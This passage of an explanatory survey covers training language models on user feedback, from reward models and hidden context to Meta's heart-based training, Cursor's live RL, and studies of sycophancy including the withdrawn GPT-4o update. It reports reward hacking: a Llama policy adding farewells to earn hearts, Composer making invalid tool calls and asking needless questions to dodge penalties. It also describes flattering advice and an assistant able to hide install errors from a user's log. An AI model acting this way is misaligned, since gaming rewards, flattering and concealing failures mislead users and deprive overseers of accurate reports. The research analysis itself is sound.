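The result changes if the well-off students sometimes choose the option they like less. If they lose only 0.3 points from the mention and choose as Bradley–Terry predicts, 43% of them pick it. Adding the 20 low-income students raises its share to 54%, so it wins. Random choices by people who barely care can therefore help a minority that cares a lot, but a developer can't rely on this.

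Student income is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context: anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of random pairs, the standard training method ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, people choose it over each of the others.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda count can reject an option that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. Suppose 60% of tenants like a polite letter best, then a firm one, then a legalistic one. The other 40% like the firm letter best, then the legalistic one, then the polite one. Borda count picks the firm letter, even though 60% of tenants prefer the polite one to either alternative.

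| Letter | Against polite | Against firm | Against legalistic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Firm | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Legalistic | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The polite letter beats both others, but the reward model gives the firm letter the highest score. If the chatbot never showed the legalistic letter, the polite one would win, so the options a company includes can change the result. The 60% could also make the polite letter win by pretending to prefer the legalistic letter to the firm one, which would reduce the firm letter's average to 40%. Users therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences even without hostile intent.

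Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always rank options by their average value if it sees only people's choices and not the hidden context behind them, even with unlimited data. The standard method still ranks options correctly in some cases, such as when the hidden differences between people act like the same kind of random noise for every option.

One proposed reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores, an approach *Diffusion Reward Models* later also proposed. It was tested on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without the model being told which instruction applied. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. One version of the new model did so 32% of the time when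 it used average scores, but 13% when it used the bottom of each range. Its accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the standard model.

This approach penalises answers that some people might strongly dislike, which is useful when people disagree about harm. It could also show a developer that students disagree about the Pell Grant, but the developer would still have to find out why the grant matters much more to some students than to others, perhaps by asking them.

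### What happens when audiences separate

Users with different views may also choose different chatbots, so each company learns from a different audience. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this could make the chatbots differ more. It cites an earlier experiment with 1,884 people in the United States, in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. This happened even when participants could earn money for accurate answers.

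To test the effect of such an audience, the researchers trained two copies of the same model with DPO. One copy learned from simulated users who were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from users with the reverse split. The training used 500 survey questions on which the two parties differed most. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, and each simulated user preferred the answer with the most support in their party and rejected the one with the least.

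The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions that also divided the parties. Averaged over five runs, the two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers to 41% of the questions, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. In every run, the differences on average matched the politics of the feedback. Some of the divergence may be random, and the researchers did not measure how much by training pairs of copies on the same mix of users.

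Pooling the feedback reduced the divergence. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, the copies disagreed on 31.9% of questions when they learned from separate audiences. The rate fell to 16.9% when half of the feedback came from the general population, and to 3.8% when all of it did. The researchers ran each condition only once.

These figures show what could happen under strong pressure and don't measure what is happening to commercial chatbots. Few real audiences are likely to be split 90 to 10, and gentler training reduced the divergence to 3.1% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3.8% for Mistral. The simulated users were also more uniform than real ones. If 55% of a party's members supported one of two answers, every simulated member would choose it. The separation would reinforce itself only if people noticed the differences this training creates and switched chatbots because of them, which the study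 didn't test.

### One shared reward model or one for each user

Pooling users' feedback makes the best use of limited data, since random mistakes average out and every user benefits from the others' choices. But it can override a minority's preferences, and someone still has to decide whose feedback to include. A separate reward model for each user would avoid averaging a poor student's preferences with those of richer students, and could also serve a tenant who likes blunt letters.

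The main drawback of separate models is that each has little data to learn from. A company with a million choices from 50,000 users has an average of only 20 per user. That is far too few to train a whole neural network, since Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do noticeably better than chance. A personal reward model for a chatbot would therefore have to share most of its parameters with everyone else's and learn only a few for each user.

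Another option is a shared reward model that uses information about each user. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes one that compares two answers on features such as clarity, relevance to the person and unjustified assumptions about them, using one set of learned weights for everybody. It correctly predicted 72.8% of choices by people who were not in its training data, compared with an average of 58.8% for existing reward models that were also given the personal information. The test included only 291 pairs for which people had a clear preference. In the researchers' example, only three of the twelve features concerned personal information, so much of the improvement may have come from better general judgement. This approach also requires the company to store personal information and process it whenever the model scores an answer.

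Personal models are also trained on only one user's choices, so other people's choices can't correct them. If one tenant keeps choosing letters that cite invented laws, a shared reward model may still learn from the tenants and lawyers who notice the problem.

Personalisation can also recreate political divisions within a single chatbot. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on balanced feedback that identified each user's party. Mistral-7B then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19% to 24% of new questions, while Qwen2.5-1.5B did so for only 3% to 4%. These figures come from only one training run per model.

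A company could pool some feedback and keep the rest personal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to sort complaints, and it classified 48% as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. The others were more personal, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the decisions in a sample. This works for complaints because users explain what they want. But when a tenant only picks one of two letters, the company can't tell whether the choice corrects a mistake or reflects personal taste unless it asks.

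## Products that learn from their users

A chatbot company can record how users react to answers, such as by adding a heart, complaining or rewriting the text, and train the next version on these reactions instead of asking users to compare answers. Researchers call feedback implicit when they infer it from behaviour, such as whether a user keeps or deletes a suggested sentence.

The software records each user's reaction, and a rule or a reward model turns it into a reward. The company trains the policy on these rewards, tests the new version on fixed prompts and releases it. It then measures how users react to the new version, which also provides data for the next round.

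Companies usually measure users' reactions with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or the new version over the same period. If the two groups' reactions differ by more than chance would explain, the new version is the likely cause. However, a change in reactions doesn't necessarily mean the answers are better.

### What a single reaction leaves out

When a tenant chooses between two letters, both letters answer the same request. A reaction to one letter also depends on the request, the tenant's mood and how the rest of the conversation went. A simple model of this is

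$$P(\text{heart}) = \sigma(a + r)$$

where σ is the logistic function, r is the quality of the answer and a covers everything else about the conversation. In a choice between two answers, a is the same for both and cancels out. With a single reaction it doesn't. A mediocre answer (r = 0) to a cheerful user (a = −5) would get a heart 0.7% of the time, while a better one (r = 1) to a frustrated user (a = −8) would get one only 0.1% of the time.

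A reward model can partly correct for this because its input includes the conversation as well as the answer. But it may still attribute feedback to the answer when the situation caused it. If people tend to give hearts at the end of pleasant conversations, when the chatbot usually says goodbye, the model will learn to score goodbyes highly. Silence is also ambiguous, since a tenant who got an excellent letter may simply have closed the window and sent it.

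*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a 2025 study from Meta, tests how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on individually labelled answers instead of pairs. The researchers took a public dataset of choices between two answers, kept one answer from each pair at random and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was 3% less accurate at predicting choices between new pairs than one trained on the original pairs. The gap became marginal above 100,000 examples.

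However, the annotators behind those labels had seen both answers. The test therefore measures how much is lost by discarding the pairing during training, which is probably less than is lost by never showing people an alternative. In addition, about half of the labels were positive, whereas real users rarely react at all.

### Heart reactions at Meta

The main part of the study used hearts, which users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to a message by pressing and holding it. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs-up clicks partly because hearts were more closely linked to continued use of the chatbot. Users had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of messages with hearts on their first day, compared with 5% for thumbs-up clicks. This is only a correlation, as people who already enjoy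 chatbots may give more hearts and come back more often.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation and an answer with or without a heart. At the natural rate, only about 1,000 of these would have had hearts, so they raised the share to 10%. On new conversations, the model scored answers with hearts above answers without them 85% of the time.

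The reward model's scores also predicted how the rate of hearts would change. For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score of their replies to 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change measured among live users. Meta could therefore estimate before a release whether a new version would get fewer hearts. But Meta had not trained any of those ten versions directly to earn hearts, so the correlation does not show that the forecast holds once training starts to exploit the reward model's errors.

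The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both learned from annotators' choices. They differed only in the weight on hearts. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live rate of hearts | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
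| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Per million prompts, these gains amount to roughly 1,100 and 1,280 hearts instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence intervals are about 1% to 19% for the smaller gain and 19% to 37% for the larger. The real uncertainty is greater because the calculation treats prompts as independent, although one person may send many.

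Meta reports that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but percentage changes in a reward score mean little when the zero point is arbitrary. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry scale, the larger fall of 0.25 means people would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. The average loss is modest, but it could be much larger for some kinds of request.

The rise in "bye" is a clear case of reward hacking. Users often gave a heart to end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one, so the policy learned to end conversations itself. The version that weighted hearts most heavily sometimes answered unclear messages with repeated farewells, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

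Otherwise, the training mostly changed the chatbot's tone, which became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

The reward model also tended to give valid refusals low scores, because users rarely respond to them with a heart. The researchers tried filtering out such examples with a small safety classifier, but this hardly helped. They left the examples in and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate, but safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point.

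Meta's researchers suggest that a future version could count hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. This would prevent a warm farewell from making up for an unhelpful answer, as it can in a weighted sum. All the live results are Meta's own figures, and the company withheld the numbers behind the 0.95 correlation.

### Accepted and rejected code at Cursor

Programmers react to suggestions far more often than chatbot users click hearts. Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion they can accept with one key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company behind Cursor trains Tab on which suggestions people accept.

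In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it has an expected reward of

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model should therefore show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the suggestion's length.

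The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people did the same amount of coding, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and they would accept about 303, so rejections would fall from 700 to 487.

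This kind of training needs on-policy data, meaning reactions to suggestions from the version being updated. Each update relies on an estimate of how the average reward would change if the current model's probabilities changed slightly, and using an older model's suggestions biases that estimate. Cursor therefore released a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours and collected data from it for the next update.

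### A coding agent that changes several times a day

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands to complete a programmer's request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the system in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026). In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It releases the new version if it passes a set of automatic tests.

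In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates, and the company's figures are the only evidence. Part of the drop in dissatisfaction could have come from the shorter waits.

Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Training made failed attempts less likely, but Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so those examples carried no penalty. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

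The second was to ask needless questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid the risk of a bad edit by asking for clarification instead. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Both problems arose because there was no penalty for doing nothing useful. For Tab, a reward of zero for showing nothing made sense, because the programmer simply kept typing. Composer's users had asked for something to be done, so a response that achieved nothing wasted their time, and the reward did not account for the wasted time.

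### Whether real users make reward hacking harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to exploit its reward, but they argue that exploits are also harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get work done and will object. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

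That last condition rules out reward hacking by assumption, because reward hacking happens when the reward does not capture what users want. The two Composer examples also provide little support for the claim. Cursor found the needless questions by monitoring how often the agent edited code, and Jackson and colleagues do not say that complaints exposed either problem.

Developers can also catch cheating in simulations, without any users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a feature missing from a program. In one case it recovered deleted code from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled a program to reconstruct what it needed. Cursor discovered both tricks with automated monitoring tools.

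The Meta study is stronger evidence against the claim. The version that said "bye" most often also got the most hearts, so it looked like the best of the three in the live test. The researchers found the problem by reading its answers. OpenAI also had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that users had appeared to like.

However, real users did expose a problem in another Meta project. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in conversations on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reward came mainly from paid annotators, who chose the more engaging of two answers. The researchers considered user signals too noisy for this role. They tried predicting several, but used only two, continued conversations and thumbs-up reactions, and only to help select training examples.

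Nie and colleagues' reward model scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. In the live test, use per active user fell by 2.9%, and the share of people using the product barely changed. The policy had over-optimised the reward. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the win rates on the two sets of prompts as a warning, and they try to keep a new version's win rate, as scored by the reward model, below 65%.

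Users could reveal this failure because the live test measured something different from the reward. In the hearts study, training and testing used the same signal, so a trick that worked in training also worked in testing. Cursor's claim is therefore most plausible when a company tests a new version on outcomes it did not train for, and when users can see that something has gone wrong.

Seven of the eight versions that Nie and colleagues released after the product's launch increased use in week-long A/B tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in the share of people using it and 19.4% in use per active user. These are again company figures, and they measure how much people used the characters, not whether the conversations helped them.

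### Learning from follow-up messages

Users who click a heart or reject a suggestion don't explain what was right or wrong, but they often do in a follow-up message. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of user messages, people tried again and added feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint. Only 1.25% of messages contained praise.

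The first method creates the missing alternative by having the model rewrite its answer in light of the user's follow-up. DPO then trains the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. For requests without useful follow-ups, the second method has the model generate 64 answers. A reward model given a summary of the user's past preferences then selects the best and worst as a training pair.

Jin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on answers it had rewritten after seeing users' follow-ups. They used OpenAI's o3 to compare the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The model won 32.5% of the comparisons before training and 52.0% after. When it rewrote answers without seeing the follow-ups, training still raised the figure to 46.3%. About 14 of the 19.5 points gained therefore came from the training process itself, and about six came from the users' feedback.

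The experiment may understate what feedback can do. To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, the researchers replaced them with new ones from the Llama model but kept the users' messages, so some complaints must have referred to faults the new answers did not have. The choice of judge may matter too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a model recognised a corrected answer 88% of the time when it could fix the error without help, but only 72% when it needed the user's feedback.

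Without filtering, learning from the rewrites improved the result by only 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 in the full version. The filter was a reward model that removed rewrites it scored lower than the originals, so the method still depended on judgements from outside the conversations. In a human study, ten people each compared answers for 50 turns and preferred the trained models to the original model about 73% of the time.

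The researchers also tested the rewrites on mathematics, where average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users in this test pointed out which step of a solution was wrong but did not correct it, and paid annotators had located the errors. Real students might not find errors as reliably.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid both the rewrite and the reward model. They show the model the user's follow-up and calculate how this changes the probability of each token in its original answer:

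$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here x is the conversation, o is the follow-up, yᵢ is the token in question and y₍<ᵢ₎ the tokens before it. Training makes tokens with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no answer, gets "YES, water is wet" and replies, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 60%, but only 6% once it has seen the complaint. The comma's value is then log(0.06/0.6) ≈ −2.3, so training makes the model more likely to stop after "YES". If the follow-up is about something else, the values are close to zero and the model hardly changes.

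The researchers trained four models on 14,000 conversations from a feedback-rich selection of WildChat. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved on all five main tests, including a rise from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to general requests. A 4-billion-parameter version gained more on that test, rising from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard questions, mostly in mathematics and code. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, the 8-billion-parameter model had smaller gains and got slightly worse on the hard questions.

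The method depends on the model interpreting the complaint correctly, and it includes no check on whether the complaint should be followed. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could gradually steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. For example, a tenant who kept asking for more threatening letters would train the chatbot to write them.

### Learning from edits

Users can also correct an answer themselves, which gives the system a demonstration. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for code completion in Tencent's CodeBuddy. When the system makes a suggestion, it records the code immediately before and after the cursor. It then tracks what the programmer writes between those two sections, and saves the result when the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code.

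The recorded code often ran well beyond what the programmer needed when the suggestion was made, so a language model cut it down to the next logical piece. Another step removed errors, passwords and personal information. For every ten examples with code, the researchers included one where the right response was to suggest nothing. With more of these examples, the model made suggestions too rarely. Supervised fine-tuning then taught a 7-billion-parameter model to produce the programmer's version directly.

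The main experiments used 50,000 examples from programmers at Tencent Cloud. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months as the team refined the method. Among users outside the company, the share was 25.0% for the earlier model and 37.6% for the new one.

These figures probably overstate the benefit. The five-month comparison was not an A/B test, so changes in the product, its users or their projects could have contributed. The share of all code that came from the AI rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. As with Cursor's Tab model, a higher acceptance rate may partly reflect fewer poor suggestions. Dong and colleagues point out that a programmer's final version may be a quick workaround that the model shouldn't copy.

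Google fine-tuned a Gemini model for its own engineers and compared it with the standard model in a live A/B test. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports that the engineers accepted about 4.5% more of the fine-tuned model's code blocks. The products and methods differ too much for a direct comparison with CodeBuddy, but Google tested both models at the same time, so changes over time can't explain its result. Tencent's and Google's results are both the companies' own figures.

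Coding products are well suited to learning from edits because their ordinary users are programmers, who are skilled at the task and can often run the code to check it. A tenant who edits an AI-written letter, by contrast, may leave in a law that the AI made up.

### Adapting to one user

The systems described so far use many people's reactions to improve a model that everyone shares. Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested their method on individual users, simulated by other language models. For a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model adapted again. If these results held in practice, people would have to write very few messages to adapt a model to their taste. But the same language model wrote the user's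 reactions and judged the results, and real users are less consistent.

A company can avoid training by choosing among existing models. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) presents a system that shows a user answers from two models in each round and asks which is better. The system estimates how much the user would like each model and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. It picks the models with the highest sum of the two, minus a penalty for cost. Before the cost penalty, a model with an estimated value of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.6 scores 1.3, which beats the 1.2 of a model with a value of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.2. The more uncertain model ranks higher because it might turn out to be better. Users can also add a comment, such as a request for a cheaper model.

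In tests with 25 OpenAI models and 20 simulated users, Nguyen and colleagues' system always found a suitable model, usually within three rounds. A simpler method that mostly chose the current favourite and occasionally tried another succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases. Each figure came from only five runs, so 80% means one failure. In a study with 51 people who didn't know which method had chosen their model, the system found cheaper models than a method that ignored cost, and people rated them about as highly or higher.

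*PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) adapts summaries of product reviews to each shopper, again without changing the language model. The system keeps a weight for each topic, such as durability or price, and uses them to select sentences from the reviews for the model to summarise. The shopper then scores the summary. Since there is no second summary to compare it with, the system compares the score with the shopper's usual one. If someone who normally gives 0.6 gives 0.8 to a summary that is mostly about durability, the weight on durability goes up.

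Roy and colleagues tested learning with simulated feedback. In a separate study, people preferred summaries tailored to a given shopping scenario over generic ones 69.9% of the time. This suggests that tailored summaries are useful, but the study did not test whether the system could learn a real shopper's preferences from scores.

Most of these tests were short, and small errors may build up when a system keeps learning from its own work. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated a small personal assistant that completed 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts that seemed to succeed. Some of the 127 simulations covered a full year. When the assistant judged its own work, it improved at first and then got worse.

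Kongsilp then trained a separate model to judge success from the user's reaction. In simulated online shopping, when users gave up but stayed polite, one version of this model mistook their messages for approval, and the assistant's performance collapsed in three of five runs. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. In four of five runs, the assistant using this version did nearly as well for two weeks as one that learned from the true outcomes. Across 97 two-week shopping runs, the share of failures among the training examples had a negative correlation with the final result (−0.81).

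The better judge could not help when users did not know the outcome. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers saw the conversation but not the company's database, so they could not check whether the assistant had done what they asked. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the examples it accepted were failures where the customer had thanked the assistant.

Accurate examples were not enough either, because there could be too few of them. In longer shopping runs, the careful judge accepted so few attempts that the assistant gradually lost its gains, and by day 60 it was no better than one that judged its own work. Those assistants still had 30 tasks a day to learn from, far more than most tenants would give a chatbot.

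## When people prefer the worse answer

A customer who thanks an assistant for a task it never completed is giving honest feedback on what they can see. Unlike careless clicks, this kind of mistake does not average out over many users. Training on such feedback can make a system worse while its ratings improve. The argument has three premises:

1. Training on feedback makes a system produce more of whatever evaluators choose.
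2. Evaluators choose by what they can see of an answer and how it makes them feel.
3. Some answers look or feel better than the alternative but are worse.

If all three are true, training favours appearance wherever appearance and quality part.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether they can stop paying rent until the landlord repairs the heating. In one answer, the chatbot says they have every right to be angry and should withhold the rent. In the other, it warns that this could get them evicted. If the tenant picks the first, the reward model learns to score that answer higher, and RLHF won't correct the score later unless the developer adds another source of information.

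Few people would dispute the first premise, which describes what RLHF is for. The second is not always true, since people can check facts before choosing, but most users have little reason to. People mainly disagree about how often the better-looking answer is the worse one. If that is rare, feedback will still improve a system overall.

### How often approval and quality part

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence from tests of five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. When users responded to an answer with "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, the assistants' accuracy fell by up to 27%.

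Sharma and colleagues tested whether human choices encouraged sycophancy by having GPT-4 label how the two answers differed on 23 features in each of 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset. Other things being equal, matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers used the reward model behind Claude 2 to select answers, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

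Agreement is often the right response, for example when a tenant correctly says that the landlord has to repair the heating. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates deserved agreement from undeserved. A language model judged how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. On a sample of 299 answers, its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched those of most human judges 92% of the time. The table compares the answers people chose with the ones they rejected.

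| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowd workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People preferred agreement by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points respectively, and much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. The results differed more when users were wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter. The preference for agreement was then 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the answer that challenged the user. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when a lot was.

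Chatbot Arena is the best guide to how ordinary users choose, because it is the only one of the three datasets in which people judged answers to their own questions for their own reasons. Its results are also the most worrying. However, the datasets differ in their questions and answers too, so the difference in results may not come from the judges being users.

Training can greatly amplify a modest preference. In HH-RLHF, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. If two answers differed only in agreeableness, the Bradley–Terry model would give the more agreeable one a reward about 0.35 higher. A chatbot that originally gave both answers equally often would give the agreeable one about 85% of the time after RLHF with β = 0.2. With the Community Alignment figures, it would do so 62% of the time. Real answers also differ in accuracy and clarity, which can outweigh agreeableness.

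*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a similar idealised case, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and traces sycophancy to people's preferences rather than to errors in the reward model. It proposes correcting the reward. The simplest correction would be to penalise agreement, but this needs a reliable way to detect agreement and would also penalise answers that rightly agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest collecting choices from a more representative group and rebalancing them so that the data do not reward agreement where users need correcting.

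Better preference data would not remove every cause of sycophancy. In tests on 14 models, placing a description of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, with no further training. AI judges can contribute too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a small model trained with judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with judges whose instructions played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect.

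### Advice that takes the user's side

Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford University studied flattery in the personal advice that AI models give, in a paper published in Science in March 2026. They tested 11 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models endorsed the user's position 49% more often than people did, according to Stanford Report's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). Some of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models still took the poster's side in 51% of these cases, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

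Mountain View Voice (2026) describes one of these cases. A group of friends found no bins in a park and left their rubbish hanging from a tree. People on the forum blamed the friends, saying that visitors to a park without bins should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

More than 2,400 people then took part in experiments. Some read about a conflict and an AI's response to it, while others discussed a conflict of their own with a chatbot. The AI was either sycophantic or not. Participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted them more and were more likely to say they would return for similar advice. Those who received sycophantic answers also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise.

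The participants rated both kinds of AI as equally objective, so they don't seem to have noticed the flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes other research in which people rated sycophantic models as less biased. In *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'* (O'Brien, 2026), one of Cheng's co-authors explains that more neutral wording with the same content made no difference. A company therefore can't solve the problem by removing compliments.

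This is strong evidence that people can prefer worse advice, but it has limits. The conversations were brief, and the researchers measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. The forum's verdict is also an imperfect standard, because its members heard only one side of each conflict.

The participants rated the advice before they could learn how it turned out. A company could ask for ratings later instead. The tenant who withheld rent may think less of the chatbot's encouragement once an eviction notice arrives. Delayed ratings should help when events expose the mistake, although fewer people would respond and the company would have to wait longer to train on the ratings. They may help less with personal conflicts, because someone the chatbot has convinced that they were right may lose a friend and still blame the friend.

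A developer can also change the answers without new ratings. Cheng's group found that telling a model to begin its answers with "wait a minute" made it more critical. But later training on users' choices may undo this change.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

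OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of users.

OpenAI's offline tests, which don't involve live users, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to go with the good results over the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

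The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes, including the use of thumbs data, had each looked beneficial alone but may have made the model more sycophantic in combination. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.

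Several changes that are harmless individually could together make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose the honest answer starts 1 point of reward ahead, and each of three changes reduces its lead by 0.4. After any two changes, the honest answer is still ahead by 0.2, but after all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. OpenAI does not report an experiment that removed its changes one at a time, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably contributed but are not a proven cause.

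The A/B test was a weak safeguard because its measures (thumbs clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage) partly overlapped with what the model had been trained to increase. Meta's test of hearts had the same problem. The expert testers used a different standard, so their doubts were informative.

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could work if people tire of flattery or learn from its consequences. But continued use would be a poor measure of long-term satisfaction, because Cheng's participants were more likely to say they would return to the sycophantic AI. It would be better to measure whether the advice had helped, such as whether the tenant got the heating repaired and kept their home.

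### When evaluators cannot see everything

People may also reward a bad result because the evidence of failure is hidden from them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software on a user's computer. It first installs the drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the card for calculations. The user sees only a log of messages. The assistant can run the CUDA installation normally or add an instruction that keeps any error message out of the log.

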